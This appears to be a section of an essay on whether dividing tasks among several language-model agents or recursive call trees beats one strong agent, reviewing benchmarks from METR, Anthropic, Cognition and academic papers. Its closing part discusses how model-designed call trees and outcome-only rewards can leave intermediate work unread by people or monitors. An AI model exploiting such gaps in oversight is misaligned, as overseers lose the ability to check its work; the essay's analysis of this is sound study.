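The time that people and monitors spend reading a tree of calls is worthwhile only if the tree does its job about as well as one strong model would. Many engineers who build agents doubt that it does. They think a single agent that sees everything avoids the mistakes that come from splitting the work, and that each new generation of models makes hand-built structure less useful.

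### The case for a single agent

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made this case in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025). Suppose a program has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. The first misreads its part and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

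Giving both workers the original request would help, but Yan argues that it is not enough. In a real product, the request usually comes after a long conversation, and the agent that divided the work has often looked things up first. Any detail from either may change what a sub-task means, so Yan wants every agent to get the full record of what the others have done. Even then, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the background and the bird may come out in different visual styles although both fit the request. Almost every action involves small decisions like these, and Yan concludes that developers should by default rule out designs in which agents make them separately.

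That leaves one agent working through the whole task in one continuous text. If the text gets too long, another model condenses it into the key events and decisions, which Yan admits is hard to do well. This is nearly the reverse of factored cognition, since Yan thinks agent teams fail mainly because each worker sees only its own part.

Yan also describes a division of work that better models made pointless. In 2024, many models were bad at editing code files, so developers had a large model describe each change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were even slightly ambiguous. By mid-2025, one model usually chose the edit and made it in a single action.

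### How much one agent can do

The best evidence for this view comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

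At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, since 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10. A horizon of 27 hours would become 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If developers spend four months building a pipeline for tasks twice as long as current models can handle, a new model may be able to do those tasks alone by the time the pipeline is finished.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

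Horizons also seem to be much shorter outside METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models do worst on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

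There is still plenty of work that one agent can't do reliably, and whether splitting it would help depends partly on how much easier the pieces are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. If a piece of a task is about as hard as a whole task of the same length, then cutting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces makes each piece much easier, but cutting those into three-minute pieces makes them only slightly easier. The pieces given to Christiano's ten-minute workers would then be smaller than today's models need, at least for software.

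### A team of searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* appeared the day after Yan's post and describes a system of several agents that does better than a single agent. When a user asks a question, a lead agent makes a plan and typically starts three to five subagents, which search at the same time, each with its own context. They return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to search further. A final agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

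A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the team succeeded because it could look up different companies separately.

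The team and the single agent did not have equal compute. Anthropic reports that an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic itself says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. The 90.2% therefore doesn't show that a team would beat a single agent given the same number of tokens, although a single agent may struggle to use that many well once its context fills up.

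Early versions also had the problems that Wentworth described in companies. The lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. For some simple questions, the lead started 50 subagents. Anthropic's engineers changed the prompt so that the lead had to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources, and clear limits. They also added rules for matching effort to the task, such as using one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

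Yan and Anthropic disagree less than the title of Yan's post suggests. Anthropic considers most coding a poor fit for teams of agents because few parts of it can be done in parallel. Yan accepts subagents that only answer a well-defined question for the main agent. Subagents that only search don't edit the code or the report, so they can't make conflicting changes.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

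To test whether the organisation itself helps, researchers have to give a single agent and a team the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Every arrangement got the same tools and the same total number of reasoning rounds, which the members of a team had to share.

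The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements. Independent workers can't communicate, and the program only joins their answers. In the leader's team, a leader divides the task, gives the workers their parts, and combines the results. This arrangement is the closest to a call tree. The last column compares the leader's team with the single agent.

| Task | One agent | Independent workers | Leader and workers | Relative change with a leader |
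|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | +81% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 0% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | −50% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% | −19% |

The extremes differ because one kind of task divides into parallel parts and the other is a sequence. To assess a company, one worker can read the news, another its official filings, and a third can study its operations, without waiting for the others. To craft a wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third was needed, and the messages used up rounds it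 could have spent on the task. Complexity doesn't explain the difference, since the two kinds of task scored 0.41 and 0.42 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1.

Agents that talked directly to one another did slightly better than a single agent on web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). But averaged over all tasks and team types, using a team made almost no difference.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This tendency is loose, since OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone on financial analysis and still gained 70% from having a leader. The 45% is also imprecise, because they calculated it from two estimated effects, one of which they could not distinguish from zero. They tested software faults and command-line tasks on only 20 problems each, so small differences there mean little.

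They also report that errors were "amplified" 17.2 times among independent workers and 4.4 times in teams with a leader. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often tasks failed. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. A leader who checks results seems to help, since independent workers did worse on five of the six tasks.

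The researchers classified the errors using a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues, which sorts 14 ways that teams of agents fail into three groups: faulty specification, misalignment between agents, and failed verification. Anthropic's vague instruction about semiconductors is a faulty specification, and the mismatched bird and background show misalignment. Verification fails when a team accepts a result without checking it properly. A single agent can also get unclear instructions or skip a check, but a team runs both risks every time one agent hands work to another.

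In a smaller study, whether dividing the work helped depended on the size of the task. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, on picking out a particular letter from every word in a list and joining the letters. In the divided version, the model split the list, solved the parts in separate calls and merged the answers. In the undivided version, it produced several answers and chose the most consistent one, so that both versions used the same amount of compute.

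Splitting didn't help with short lists. It started to help somewhere between 20 and 50 words, or between 10 and 20 when the prompts contained only examples of unrelated tasks. Short lists don't benefit because the splitting and merging steps can themselves fail. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the best possible result is 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 94%. That is below the 99% a model might achieve on a short list without splitting, but far above the 40% it might achieve on a long one.

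The researchers also tried a task in which one part needs the result of another. The model had to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. It could label its first sub-problem P-1 and write the second as "Reverse the following list: {P-1}", and the program would insert the first answer before making the second call. When the model got the notation wrong, the second call could contain an instruction to reverse a list but no list. The merging call was allowed to repair such mistakes. Dividing the work gave better results on this task once the list had about six or seven words.

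A few lines of code would solve either task, so the exact lengths matter little. But together with the results of Kim and colleagues, they suggest that dividing the work still helps better models, though only on harder tasks than before.

### Models that write their own call trees

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced recursive language models in December 2025 and later revised them. The model designs the tree of calls while it works, by writing code that calls models on slices of a stored input. It sees only a short excerpt of what each piece of code prints, and the full results stay in variables. The process ends when the code stores an answer in a variable called Final.

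Suppose the input is a long list of quiz questions, and the task is to find all pairs in which one question asks for a person and the other for a place. The model might write a program like this:

```
for each entry in the input:
  label = call(entry)                  -> "person", "place", "number" ...
  labels = labels + label
Final = every pair with the right labels    (ordinary code, no model)
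```

A list of 1,000 questions contains 499,500 pairs, but the workers make only 1,000 small judgments, and ordinary code does the rest without error. This program has one level of calls. With two levels, a call can start another recursive model, which writes its own program for its part of the input.

The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling the sub-calls. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent that reads the input from a file. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column, which combines precision and completeness.

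| System | Code repository | 1,000 documents | Long list | Pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the input in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, no calls below the top | 58 | 88 | 36 | 43.9 |
| One level of calls | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66 | 92 | 57 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone is a weak baseline on the first two tasks, because many of the inputs don't fit into its context. OpenCode is a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the tree, so most of the gain on these tasks evidently comes from keeping the input outside the prompt. On the pairs task, however, no ordinary agent came close to the tree. When the top model couldn't call other models, it had to guess the labels from keywords instead of having a worker read every line.

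The researchers did not give the methods equal compute, but they report costs. On the long list, one level of calls cost an average of 43 cents a question, compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone. On the pairs, the averages were 33 cents and 16 cents. A few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the averages for the calls, and the median run with calls was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone.

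Deeper trees hurt Qwen3-Coder, an open model for programming, on three of the four tasks. Going from one level to three lowered its score from 56% to 44% on the code repository, from 48% to 32% on the long list, and from 23% to 21% on the pairs, but raised it from 45% to 69% on the documents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's frequent syntax errors, which stop a program from running. With one level, only the top model writes a program and its workers just read text and reply, but with more levels the workers write programs too. If one program in ten failed for good and the top program started 20 others, all 21 would work only about 11% of the time (0.9²¹). GPT-5 makes far fewer syntax errors and mostly benefited from greater depth.

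*Chained* versions replace the branching tree with a sequence. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, 2026), each fresh copy of the model takes over from the last. It can read the original problem and the whole input, but instead of the earlier conversation it gets a short summary, a page of working notes and files of evidence. To count events in a transcript, one copy might list the candidates, the next correct the list, and a third count the events. This resembles Ought's programming relay, except that each copy has enough time to read the notes and is instructed to leave the work in a state the next copy can use.

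With GPT-5-mini, the chain raised accuracy on four collections of long-text tasks: from 87% to 92%, from 44% to 59%, from 41% to 52%, and, on the hardest, from 14% to 38%. It cost about two and a half times as much per task, 31.5 cents instead of 12.5. Mitra and Ulukus planned to compare the two with equal compute but had not yet done so. Their baseline was an ordinary model with tools, so we can't tell from these results how much the chain adds to a single recursive model.

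The systems here mostly cost two to four times as much as one agent or model, well below the tenfold slowdown that Christiano thought would nearly doom his scheme. Anthropic's parallel searches also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. But these systems are trees of a few large workers, and a tree of thousands of tiny calls with several votes on each, like MAKER's, would cost far more on most tasks.

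### Where division pays

The comparisons favour dividing the work when the parts can be done in parallel. This is true of the finance tasks and the search for board members, and mostly true of fact-checking, but not of crafting in Minecraft.

Long inputs are another good reason to divide the work, especially if most of the text is irrelevant to the final answer. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends a separate agent when a sub-task produces more than 1,000 tokens that the main agent mostly doesn't need and it is clear what to extract. For example, a customer-service agent can have another agent read a customer's order history and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. But OpenCode's scores show that one agent with a file and a search tool may do just as well, unless the answer depends on a judgment about nearly every line.

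Division also works better when somebody can check the pieces or the result. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026) looks back at demonstrations in which large numbers of agents built a 200,000-line web browser and a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code for a machine). Both projects had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. The teams of agents that solved mathematics problems had such a test in Lean.

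By then Yan had also changed part of the earlier advice. Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but only one of them writes the code. A second agent reviews each proposed change and finds an average of two bugs, about 58% of them severe. To Yan's surprise, the review works best if the reviewer has seen none of the writer's work except the change itself. The reviewer has a short prompt, and it can question a user instruction that the writer simply followed. The writer, which has the full context, then decides which of the reviewer's complaints to act on. Cognition reported these results about its own product and did not compare them with those of one agent that uses the same compute to check its own work. Still, they support an idea from factored cognition that Yan had rejected in 2025, that a worker can benefit from not having the full context.

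Larger jobs remain difficult. Cognition lets a managing agent divide a week's work among other agents, but managers tend to give overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and they write as if the workers shared their context. A worker that discovers something relevant to the others doesn't pass it on unless developers have set it up to do so. Yan considers large networks of freely negotiating agents "mostly a distraction" and prefers a manager that splits the work, collects the results and reports back. This structure is a call tree, though each worker may run for hours.

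Policy advice and alignment research often involve long documents that separate workers could read, but the central judgments in both fields depend on one another, and most of them have no such test.

### Who decides on the split

In the early experiments, people or fixed code divided the task. In most newer systems a model divides it, though people still influence how.

*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes one way of doing this in an agent called DOLORES, short for Deep Layered Reasoning Scaffold. It handles a request x in two steps:

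DOLORES(x) = execute(model(x)).

The inner step turns the request into a small formal model of the problem. Parts of that model can be direct questions to a language model or new calls to DOLORES, which divides those parts in the same way. A user can steer how the work is divided by adding examples of good divisions to the language model's standing instructions, without writing a new program.

Guidance on how to divide a problem can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a collection of long problems built from interdependent parts. The model answered in one of three ways: directly, as a recursive system that chose its own divisions, or as a recursive system that had the researchers' hints on how to divide the problem.

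| Subject | Direct answer | Own divisions | Divisions with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| All | 39% | 51% | 66% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse with its own approach than when it answered directly, but with the hints it did better than a direct answer. In logic and chess, part of the improvement may come simply from being able to run code. The results still show that a strong recent model could carry out a good division in subjects where it often failed to find one. The test's makers had built each problem from smaller parts, so there were parts to find.

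Reppert and colleagues hoped that people could still follow the work once models designed the division. A tree designed by a model is in one way easier to read than an office full of messages, since a short program specifies exactly which calls to make and how to combine the answers. However, the model writes a new program for every task. A developer can study a fixed pipeline once and then use it thousands of times, but would have to examine these programs one by one. In a recursive language model, the workers' answers can also go straight into variables. The top model sees only excerpts, and code assembles the result, so quite possibly no person or model ever reads most of the intermediate answers.

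Anthropic uses records of what its research agents do to find out why a search failed. When it evaluates the agents, it judges whether the outcome is right and the process reasonable. It can't check their steps against a prescribed list, because two runs may reach the same answer by different valid routes. For agents that make lasting changes, such as to a database, it had the most success judging the final state instead of each step. This is sensible engineering, but it moves from process supervision back towards outcomes.

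Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to divide long texts by rewarding it only when its final answer passed an automatic check. The skill carried over from texts of 64,000 tokens to texts of a million. But this reward favours any division that leads to the right answer, even one that no person could follow.
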